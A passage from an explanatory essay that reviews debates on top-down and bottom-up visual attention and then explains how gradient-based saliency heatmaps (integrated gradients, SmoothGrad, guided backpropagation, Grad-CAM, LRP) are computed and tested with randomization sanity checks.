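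These figures are evidence against the claim that goals are unimportant. They do not measure how often people use deliberate control outside the laboratory, which Theeuwes's claim is mostly about.

The dispute is also about what "top-down" means. Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"*, observe that psychologists have usually applied the term to any influence of context, learning or expectation, which would include selection history. Egeth (2018), in *Comment on Theeuwes's Characterization of Visual Selection*, agrees and asks how long it will be before someone adds a fourth category. Theeuwes replies that a term covering everything except the stimulus explains very little. He also objects to the suggestion that goals can intrude unintentionally, because an experimenter could then explain any result by a hidden change of goal.

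Theeuwes's narrow definition of "top-down" is more useful for designing experiments. Someone who keeps attending to red after learning that green will be rewarded is in a different state from someone who is looking for red on purpose, and calling both "top-down" hides the difference. But it also makes it easier to conclude that top-down control is rare.

More recent evidence suggests that goals and history operate at the same time. In *Past and present goals are represented concurrently during visual search*, Koevoet, Van Moorselaar and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. In one experiment, 42 people looked for a diamond among seven squares. On half the trials, an always accurate cue told them where the diamond would appear. The diamond's position was random, so its position on the previous trial didn't help people find it. The researchers could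 work out both the previous and the current position from the recordings, even when people already knew where to attend.

The current position produced the stronger signal. When people had the cue, the previous position had no significant effect on their speed and only a modest one on their accuracy. These results fit both Theeuwes's view that history operates automatically and his critics' view that goals dominate behaviour when people have them. Koevoet and colleagues interpret the two signals as layers of one priority map. Scalp recordings can show that both signals are present, but they are weaker evidence that both feed into the same map. The study also covers only the effect of the previous trial, and reward may work differently.

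The distinction between bottom-up and top-down therefore holds, but these are not the only two influences on attention. Woodman leaves room for others when he says researchers agree that there are "at least two types of factors".

### What draws the eye in real scenes

Most of these experiments used simple shapes. In photographs of real scenes, contrast predicts gaze poorly, and people may instead look at what is meaningful. To test this, Henderson and Hayes developed meaning maps, reviewed in *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019). The researchers cut each photograph into many patches and had people recruited online rate how meaningful each patch was. The combined ratings form a map in the same format as a saliency map, so both are easy to compare with a gaze map.

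In *Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description* (2018), Henderson and his co-authors found that maps of meaning and maps of visual contrast both predicted where people looked while describing a scene. But meaningful places also tend to stand out visually. When the researchers controlled for this overlap, meaning still explained some of the variation in gaze, but contrast explained none.

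Meaning maps also have a weakness, because raters judge each patch separately, while an object's importance can depend on the rest of the scene. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of someone replacing the batteries in a remote control. A sheet of blue paper stands out most, and a pair of sunglasses is the most meaningful object when judged on its own. Erasing either of them hardly changes how people describe the scene, but erasing the remote control changes their descriptions a great deal.

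Murlidaran and Eckstein made 18 pairs of photographs that differed by a small edit, such as a moved object or a change in someone's posture. The edit changed what was happening in the scene but had little effect on the saliency map or the meaning map. The researchers measured importance by erasing one object at a time and having raters judge how much other people's descriptions of the scene changed. In one pair, both photographs contained a projector and some clothes, but the projector was important in the first photograph and the clothes were important in the second.

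Two hundred people then viewed the photographs in four groups of 50, which looked freely, described the scene, searched for an object or counted objects. The free-viewing group's gaze maps correlated at 0.54 with the describing group's, 0.42 with the counting group's and 0.32 with the searching group's. In a separate comparison using groups of 12, the maps for free viewing and describing correlated at 0.40, only slightly below the 0.46 between two free-viewing groups.

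The edits also changed where free viewers looked. Their gaze maps for the two photographs in a pair differed much more than the saliency maps did, and more than the meaning maps or the predictions of DeepGaze II. People looked at the same object more often when it was important to the scene than when it was not, so the object's appearance cannot explain the difference. The result also held in the 20 photographs where viewers did not think the important object was the one being looked at or held, so viewers were not simply following the gaze or hands of people in the pictures.

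Looking at the important object also helped people understand the scene. In a second experiment, two groups of 15 people saw each photograph for half a second. One group had their eyes fixed on an important object and the other on an unimportant one. The first group's descriptions were closer to those of people who had unlimited time to look.

This study has some limits. Its main analysis excluded fixations on people, although erasing a person changed the descriptions most in 28 of the 36 photographs. In predicting all fixations, a map of each object's importance did better than a contrast model but only about as well as meaning maps and DeepGaze II. The photographs were also deliberately unusual. Photographers normally make the important object conspicuous and put it near the centre, so contrast can predict gaze in ordinary photographs without causing it.

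The study also casts doubt on the common use of free viewing to test bottom-up attention. If people try to understand what they see even without instructions, they still have a goal. Theeuwes could reply that people look at the important parts of a scene out of lifelong habit rather than by decision, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

### Criteria for attending

Theeuwes and his critics disagree about what controls selection, but they largely agree on how to detect it. Their experiments suggest three criteria that could apply to any system. The system must have a limited capacity, so that extra items make it slower or less accurate. Selecting one item must improve its performance on that item and worsen its performance on others, compared with a neutral condition. The selected information must also affect what the system does next. An accurate map of the conspicuous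 places in a scene meets this last criterion only if the system uses it to decide what to process.

Attention does not require a goal, because a flash that distracts someone from their work has still drawn their attention. To show that a system has top-down attention, a researcher would have to keep the input the same, change the task and find that the selection changed too, as Yarbus did with Repin's painting. If a conspicuous but irrelevant item interfered with the task, as the oddly coloured circle did, that would be evidence of bottom-up attention. If the system kept favouring an inconspicuous item that was no longer rewarded or relevant, that would be evidence of selection history.

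## How are gradient-based heatmaps computed, and what does each value mean?

These criteria concern what a system selects, whereas engineers designed heatmaps to measure importance to an output. In machine learning, "saliency" has had a similar meaning since at least 1990.

### The word "saliency" in machine learning

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) is about making networks smaller by deleting weights. It defines a weight's saliency as the change in training error that deleting the weight would cause. Measuring this directly would mean deleting the weights one at a time and testing the network after each deletion, so Le Cun and colleagues estimated it instead:

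saliency of a weight = h × u² ÷ 2

Here u is the value of the weight, and h is the curvature of the error, which is how fast the error's slope changes as the weight changes. The slope itself would be useless because the method assumes that training ends at a low point of the error, where the slope is zero for every weight, however important. In a network that reads handwritten digits and has about 2,600 adjustable weights, the estimates predicted the rise in error well until about 800 weights had been removed.

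In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (1995), Mørch, Kjems and colleagues applied the idea to inputs instead of weights. They trained networks on PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity, and defined an input's saliency as the change in training error when that input is removed. One network used 64 scans of eight people to predict how often they were moving their eyes. Its saliency map highlighted the visual cortex, as other analyses of the same scans had. The map showed what the network relied on across all 64 scans, so it did not explain the output for any single scan.

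*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the kind of picture that people now usually mean by "saliency heatmap". Its "class saliency map" is computed for one image and one label, using the gradient of the class score.

None of these three papers cites Koch and Ullman or any other work on saliency maps in vision science, even though the 1995 network was predicting eye movements. Mørch and colleagues took the term from *Optimal Brain Damage*. Simonyan and colleagues cite neither of the other two papers, and the similar technique they mention is a 2010 method for explaining individual classifications. They may still have known the older meaning, which was common in computer vision by then. But nothing in the papers suggests that these maps were meant as models of attention.

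### The effect of a tiny change

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model simple enough to read directly. In a linear model, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the score depends on it. A deep network is not linear, but for images very close to a given photograph, a linear formula approximates it:

class score ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

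The x's are the pixel values, b is a constant, and each w is the gradient of the class score with respect to its pixel value. A gradient of 2 means that raising the pixel value by 0.001 would raise the score by about 0.002. It does not mean that the pixel contributed two points to the score, or that raising its value by 1 would add two points.

Backpropagation computes all the gradients in a single backward pass through the network. It starts at the class score and works back layer by layer, multiplying by the weights. Many layers also apply ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If ReLU set a unit's number to zero, a tiny change to that number would not change the class score, so backpropagation passes no gradient back through that unit.

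Each pixel of a colour image has three gradients, one for each colour value. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the minus signs and used the largest of the three as the pixel's heatmap value. The brightest pixels in their heatmaps are therefore those where a small change would raise or lower the score most.

They expected these places to lie on the object, and tested this in a competition to draw boxes around objects. They used the heatmaps and a program that extended the highlighted areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose training data showed where the objects were. High gradients therefore fall on the object often enough to help find it. But the test measured only how well the heatmaps locate objects, and a network can also depend on the background.

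The way gradients are converted to colours also affects the heatmap. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* why ignoring minus signs often helps with photographs. A dark ball on a bright background tends to have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are evidence of a ball. But without the signs, the heatmap no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. They also found that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the program caps these values, the heatmap may be almost entirely black.

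### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient heatmaps usually look speckled. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, as Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged, but they suspected that the gradient jumps about over distances too small to matter. They changed a photograph so slightly that people could not see the difference and the network still classified it correctly. Even so, the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages out these fluctuations:

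SmoothGrad value = average gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise added

A SmoothGrad value is therefore the average effect of a tiny change across many images close to the original. The heatmaps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Because these results were judged by eye, they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

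Sources disagree somewhat about what the averaging does. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, under mild conditions, the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over noisy copies of the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports another group's conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the network's own function. Both can be true, because the averaging does not change the network or its jagged gradient.

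The result also depends on whether the program drops the minus signs before or after averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in one copy and −2 in another, the average is 0, but the average size is 2. The original SmoothGrad formula keeps the signs while averaging. Sarpong and Commey write the formula with the signs removed before averaging, and note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

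### When the gradient is zero

A gradient describes what would happen if a pixel changed, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. The method called gradient times input applies this rule to a deep network:

contribution of a pixel = pixel value × gradient

If each gradient is multiplied by its pixel's value, a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a gradient of 2 gets 1.6. These heatmaps often look sharper than plain gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradients have none.

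Multiplying by the input does not help if the gradient is zero because the score has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose part of a network responds fully once a beak is clear enough. Making the beak slightly clearer or fainter then changes nothing, although the score might collapse without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has a single input:

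f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 1. It stays at 1 for any larger x, because 1 − x is then negative and ReLU turns it into 0. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input (2 × 0). Yet the output is 1 higher than at x = 0, and only x could have raised it. Le Cun and colleagues had a similar problem with weights, since a slope of zero does not show that something is unimportant.

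SmoothGrad would help only if the noise moved some copies of the input onto the sloping part of the function. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 per cent of the noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the gradient is 1. The average gradient is therefore about 0.02, which would hardly show in a heatmap.

### Sharing out a difference

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method called integrated gradients, which follows the output all the way from a baseline to the actual input:

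integrated gradient of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the image and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the image. If the baseline is black, the photograph gradually brightens. The integral is the pixel's average gradient over these inputs, and the program multiplies it by the pixel's value in the image minus its value in the baseline. In practice, the program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced values of α.

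In the example, the path runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

This equality is an example of completeness, the general property that the integrated gradients of all the pixels add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Each value is therefore a pixel's share of that difference, and it can be negative. If the computed values do not add up to roughly that difference, the program needs more points along the path.

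However, many ways of dividing the credit add up to the right total. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

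Integrated gradients was originally claimed to be the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of conditions, each of which is satisfied by integrated gradients alone within a class of methods. The method is therefore a principled way to divide credit among inputs, but only for someone who accepts one of those sets of conditions.

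The method has also helped to find at least one fault in a network's design. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical values although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which prevented it from properly combining information about atoms and their bonds.

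### What the baseline changes

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. If the baseline is a black image, this difference is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit whatever their gradients are. Gradient times input has the same problem if black has the value 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, but whose heatmap would never highlight the ball.

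In an invented version of this example, the score is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the ball. The background is white (1) and the ball is black (0), so the score is 1. Three plain baselines then divide the credit in three ways:

| Baseline image | Score for the baseline | Credit to the black ball | Credit to the white background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
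| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same photograph and network, and the credits in each row add up to 1. Each baseline has a score of zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The ball gets no credit with the black baseline because it is already black, and the background gets none with the white baseline because it is already white. The plain gradient is −1 for the ball and 1 for the background, so a heatmap of absolute values would highlight both equally.

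Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because a black image contains no objects. They grant that an image of random noise contains none either, but say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

Sarpong and Commey discuss several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the photograph and the average of all the training images. The average image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey, so pixels of that grey would get no credit. Another option is to average the results over many baselines drawn from the training images, so that no single colour always counts as "nothing". They also note that a path from a black image passes through images unlike any in the training data, so training has not constrained the gradients there.

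The baseline also affects what a negative value means. With a black baseline, a negative value means that brightening the pixel lowered the score on average along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline with a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the damaged spots received positive values and the interiors negative ones, and they concluded that the network focuses on the edges. But the negative values alone do not show that the interior counted against the diagnosis, because the interior would also get negative values if the spot were darker than the tissue around it and the network treated that darkness as a sign of disease.

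### What guided backpropagation alters

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a variant of an earlier visualisation method. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU unit if the unit was active when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation keeps this condition and also replaces any negative signal with zero (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016). The aim is to show only the pixels that support the output.

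Because of this change, the result is no longer a derivative of the network. Suppose a pixel value x feeds two units, each of which outputs ReLU(x), and the score is 3 times the first output minus 2 times the second. When x is positive, the score is 3x − 2x = x, so the true gradient is 1. Guided backpropagation keeps the 3 and discards the −2, so it gives the pixel a value of 3, even though raising x by 0.1 would raise the score by only 0.1. If the weights were 2 and −2, the pixel would have no effect on the score, but guided backpropagation would still give it a value of 2.

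The value therefore measures how strongly a pixel is connected to the score through routes that are positive at every step, and leaves out routes that lower the score. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that far more pixels are zero than in the true gradient, which helps explain why the heatmaps look so clean.

Guided backpropagation's heatmaps can look clean without responding to the label. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows two of them for a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the one for "cat" looks almost the same as the one for "dog". Guided backpropagation also does not solve saturation. In the one-input network, the ReLU is inactive at x = 2, so the method gives 0 there, just like the gradient.

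### Grad-CAM and the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the activation maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because they expected its filters to respond to things like object parts, while its maps still record roughly where in the image those parts are. The program first computes the gradient of the class score for every cell of every activation map, and then makes two calculations:

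coefficient of a map = average gradient over all the cells of that map

value at a cell = ReLU(sum, over all maps, of coefficient × activation at that cell)

In an invented example with two maps, one filter responds to beaks and has a coefficient of 0.5, and the other responds to fur and has a coefficient of −0.3. At a cell where their activations are 8 and 2, the sum is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. Where the activations are 1 and 6, the sum is 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, which ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU step because cells with negative sums probably belong to other objects. Without ReLU, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

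A Grad-CAM value is therefore a weighted sum of late-layer activations. It shows where the filters that, on average, raise the score are active, and does not measure the effect of changing the pixels there. That is why, in the network that Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built, Grad-CAM highlighted a part of the image that could not affect the score.

Some convolutional networks average each activation map over the whole image and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In these networks, a cell's heatmap value before the final ReLU is its contribution to the class score, up to a constant factor. In other networks, later layers can combine the maps in more complicated ways, so the value only approximates that contribution.

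Unlike guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM gave clearly different heatmaps for the cat and the dog. It also located objects better than the gradient did: when Selvaraju and colleagues used each method to draw a box for the network's most likely label, the error rate was 56.5 per cent with Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent with the gradient. They also multiplied the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation heatmaps together, and the result, called Guided Grad-CAM, showed details such as the cat's stripes. That detail comes from guided backpropagation, so Guided Grad-CAM's values are not derivatives either.

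### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it divides the class score itself. Each unit passes its part of the score back to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit holds 6 points and its two inputs contributed in a 2:1 ratio, they receive 4 and 2 points. The total stays the same at every layer, so a pixel's final value is its share of the class score under this rule.

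Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can give the same output for every input and still get different LRP heatmaps, because the shares depend on how the network is built. This matters more to someone who wants to know which inputs the score depends on than to someone who wants to know how the score passed through a particular network.

### How a 2026 taxonomy classifies the methods

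Sarpong and Commey classify these methods by their design choices, including how to represent a missing feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow from it, how to alter the input, and what total to preserve when working backwards. Integrated gradients belongs to the path-based family. The gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and LRP form a second family because each relies on a backward pass. Grad-CAM belongs to a third, and two more families use Shapley values and altered inputs.

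This classification groups methods mainly by how a program computes their values, so methods in the same family can measure quite different things. The gradient and guided backpropagation are in the same family, although only the gradient is a derivative. Gradient times input is also in that family, but integrated gradients reduces to it when the baseline is zero and the gradient is taken only at the image itself.

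Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes assumptions, so researchers should report the choices behind a heatmap with it. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically). This disagreement doesn't show that any of the methods was wrong, because, as in the saturation example, changing a pixel slightly can have no effect on the output even when that pixel accounts for much of the difference between the outputs for the image and for a black image.

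## Do heatmaps depend on what the network has learned?

To test whether a heatmap reflects a network's training, researchers can destroy what the network has learned and see whether the heatmap changes. Comparing heatmaps with one another can't settle this. Training changes only the weights, so a heatmap that stays the same after researchers replace the weights with random numbers can't be showing anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, one that randomizes the weights and one that randomizes the training labels.

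### Randomizing the weights

The first test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for one photograph. The researchers replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the class scores, with random numbers and recompute the heatmap. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. In another version, they randomize only one layer, which shows how much the heatmap depends on that layer.

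The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional network whose top five guesses included the right label for 93.9 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. The researchers randomized it in 17 steps. They also used two much smaller networks, one of them convolutional, on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and clothes (Fashion MNIST).

They compared pairs of heatmaps using four similarity measures. Two of the measures rank the pixels by importance and correlate the rankings, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the heatmaps patch by patch, and the last measure compares the directions of their edges. Identical heatmaps score 1 on all four measures, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

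The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any of the networks, even when every weight was random. But Grad-CAM's result depends partly on how similarity is measured. By SSIM on Inception v3, its heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several steps of randomization, their heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation with the original heatmaps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

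The outline remains visible because both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the black background of an MNIST image gets a score of zero. The white digit's pixels still get nonzero scores, perhaps −0.7 for one and 0.4 for the next. If the heatmap ignores the minus signs, the whole digit appears even when the gradients are random.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the designers of integrated gradients, replied that their method passes the randomization test when the comparison keeps the signs of the attribution scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. This is a fair defence of the scores, but it is less help to someone looking at an unsigned heatmap, who would see the same bird whether or not the network had been trained.

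### Training on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures before training, so a picture of a 7 might carry the label "2". A network can still learn such labels by memorising the pictures one by one. They trained the small networks until the networks got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing. They then compared the heatmaps from these networks with those from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures.

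This test avoids an obvious objection to the first one, that nobody uses a network with random weights. Both networks here are fully trained, but only one has learned anything general about digits.

The gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlighted areas became more broken up. Guided backpropagation's heatmap changed visibly this time but still gave positive values to most of the digit. The heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign. The researchers warn that an analyst could easily take such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had only memorised nonsense.

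### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on the same photographs and got pictures strikingly like some of the heatmaps. The most similar heatmaps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also changed least when the network's weights were randomized. Clark and colleagues later saw a similar resemblance in their watermark experiment.

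To see where the edges come from, the researchers analysed a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a final sum. In such a network, the gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. An invented example with a single row of pixels shows the effect. Each pixel has a unit that computes:

output = ReLU(3 × pixel − left neighbour − right neighbour)

The class score is the sum of these outputs. The pixels on the left have a brightness of 0.1, and those on the right have a brightness of 1. Within each flat area, all the units are active. A pixel's own unit contributes 3 to its gradient and each of its two neighbours' units contributes −1, so the gradient is 1.

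At the boundary, the last dark pixel's unit computes 0.3 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0. Because that unit is inactive, the gradients across the boundary are 1, 2, −2, 2 and 1 from left to right. A heatmap of their absolute values is brightest along the edge, even though the weights 3 and −1 were chosen arbitrarily and the network was never trained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but did not prove it.

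### How guided backpropagation copies the image

Guided backpropagation produces similar heatmaps after the network's weights are randomized, but the plain gradient does not. The similarity to an edge detector does not explain this difference. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offered a theoretical explanation. As Adebayo and colleagues summarise it, guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, and under certain conditions it gives the same result for different sets of random weights.

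The mechanism is visible in a very small network. Suppose a patch of the image consists of a white pixel and a black one, (1, 0), and there are four filters:

(1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1)

The first two filters give 1 on the patch, and the other two give −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Suppose each filter appears in two units, one that adds its output to the class score and one that subtracts it. The two outputs always cancel, so the score is 0 for every image and the true gradient is (0, 0).

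Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it ignores the units that subtract. It returns the sum of the two active filters, (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). This is the original patch at twice the brightness, even though the network's output never changes.

A large random network works in roughly the same way. A filter tends to respond to patches that resemble it a little. When many active filters are added together, the resemblance builds up and their other differences from the patch average out. Guided backpropagation only adds filters, so its heatmap looks like the image, while the true gradient subtracts about as many as it adds and looks like noise. This explains why an untrained network's heatmap shows the object, but a trained network's weights are not random, so its heatmap may show the object for a different reason.

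Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a related problem in many other methods that modify the backward pass, including forms of LRP. It arises when a method passes only positive amounts from layer to layer. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes twice its amount to the unit directly below and once its amount to the other. The backward pass starts from (1, 0) for "cat" and from (0, 1) for "dog":

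| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) |

After three layers, the two labels produce nearly the same pattern, and with more layers the difference would become too small to see. Randomizing the top layers of such a network mostly changes the starting amounts, so the heatmap can hardly change.

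### The choice of task

A trained and an untrained network may also have similar heatmaps because the same heatmap is right for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct heatmap for the trained network should mark the digit, and an untrained network might well respond to it too. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object near the centre. If the same heatmap is right for both networks, the similarity is not evidence against the heatmap method.

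In the language of causal analysis, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns, and also which pictures the researchers use to compare it with the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose averaging over different tasks:

effect of training on a picture's heatmap = average over tasks of (heatmap for the network trained on that task − heatmap for the untrained network)

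The 2018 experiments used only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which training should change the heatmap. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for this network and an untrained one.

In another experiment, the researchers added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, and both were right 99 per cent of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

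They also made pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The label always came from one group of five categories, which included espresso, and never from the group that included baboon. After training, the network classified about 77 per cent of the pairs correctly, and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. With random weights, it highlighted both pictures.

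These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the weights. They do not show that its heatmaps depend on training for ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found almost no change after randomizing the weights. Yona and Greenfeld present example heatmaps rather than similarity scores, so their evidence does not show how large the change typically is. They conclude that the randomization test may be too weak to separate the methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass it on the new tasks.

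### Noise gets a good score

The similarity measure can mislead as well. A method does well in the test if its heatmaps before and after randomization are dissimilar, and Binder and colleagues proved that random noise gets almost the best possible score by SSIM. Part of the formula for SSIM is:

pattern similarity = (2 × covariance + c) ÷ (variance of heatmap A + variance of heatmap B + c)

The covariance measures how far the two heatmaps rise and fall together within a patch, and c is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and c is 0.01. If the heatmaps share much of their structure, with a covariance of 0.8, the result is 1.61 ÷ 2.01 = 0.80. If both are independent noise, the covariance is about 0 and the result is about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and generated new random noise each time would therefore outperform nearly every real heatmap method.

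The gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise, and adding noise to an explanation improves its score on the weight-randomization test even though it makes the explanation less informative. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the weights from the noisiness of the method, so researchers should not use it to rank methods.

### What survives in a randomized network

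Randomizing the top layers also leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave that patch unmarked before and after the randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, when they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. Grass and lake surface stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the details of a face stayed prominent.

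Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two units feed into a random layer, and one has ten times the activation of the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the stronger unit's contribution is positive, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the weaker one contributes more. A hundred weak units together would contribute more than the strong one a quarter of the time. But on the whole, the parts of the input that strongly activate the lower layers will still dominate the output, and therefore the heatmap.

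Some designs also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the layer's output. Randomizing the layer does not affect the input carried around it. When Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer with a skip connection in a network called ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. The heatmap barely changed either, which is expected if the network still works in much the same way.

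These points apply most strongly when only part of the network is random. They are a weaker defence of a method whose heatmap looks the same after researchers randomize every layer, because no learned features remain. Such a network may still respond strongly to edges, but those responses come from the image and the network's design.

### Guided backpropagation under occlusion

Binder and colleagues began their study because another kind of test had given nearly the opposite ranking. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-rated regions in each heatmap, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

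So a method that barely depends on the network's weights in one test finds regions that matter to the output in the other. Five of the six researchers had helped design LRP, which also does badly in randomization tests, so they had some stake in the result. But the two findings are compatible, because a method that partly copies the image, emphasising edges and textured objects, will often highlight places where blurring worsens the performance of a network that recognises objects. It could do this without using much of what that particular network had learned.

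Later results fit this explanation. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) measured how well heatmaps for VGG-16 fell inside the outlines of labelled objects. Guided backpropagation, computed at an early layer, scored 0.632, compared with 0.554 for integrated gradients and 0.425 for random heatmaps. A heatmap would score well on this measure if it copied the object well or if it reflected the network's use of the object.

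Binder and colleagues admit that their occlusion test is imperfect because blurring produces unnatural images. But they argue that it at least concerns a trained network that someone might use. They would keep the randomization test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the heatmap at all.

### Revised tests

Hedström and colleagues (2024) changed what the test measures. Their "efficient" version randomizes the whole network at once and does not compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. Instead, it measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, according to the formula in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025):

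score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) ÷ complexity with trained weights

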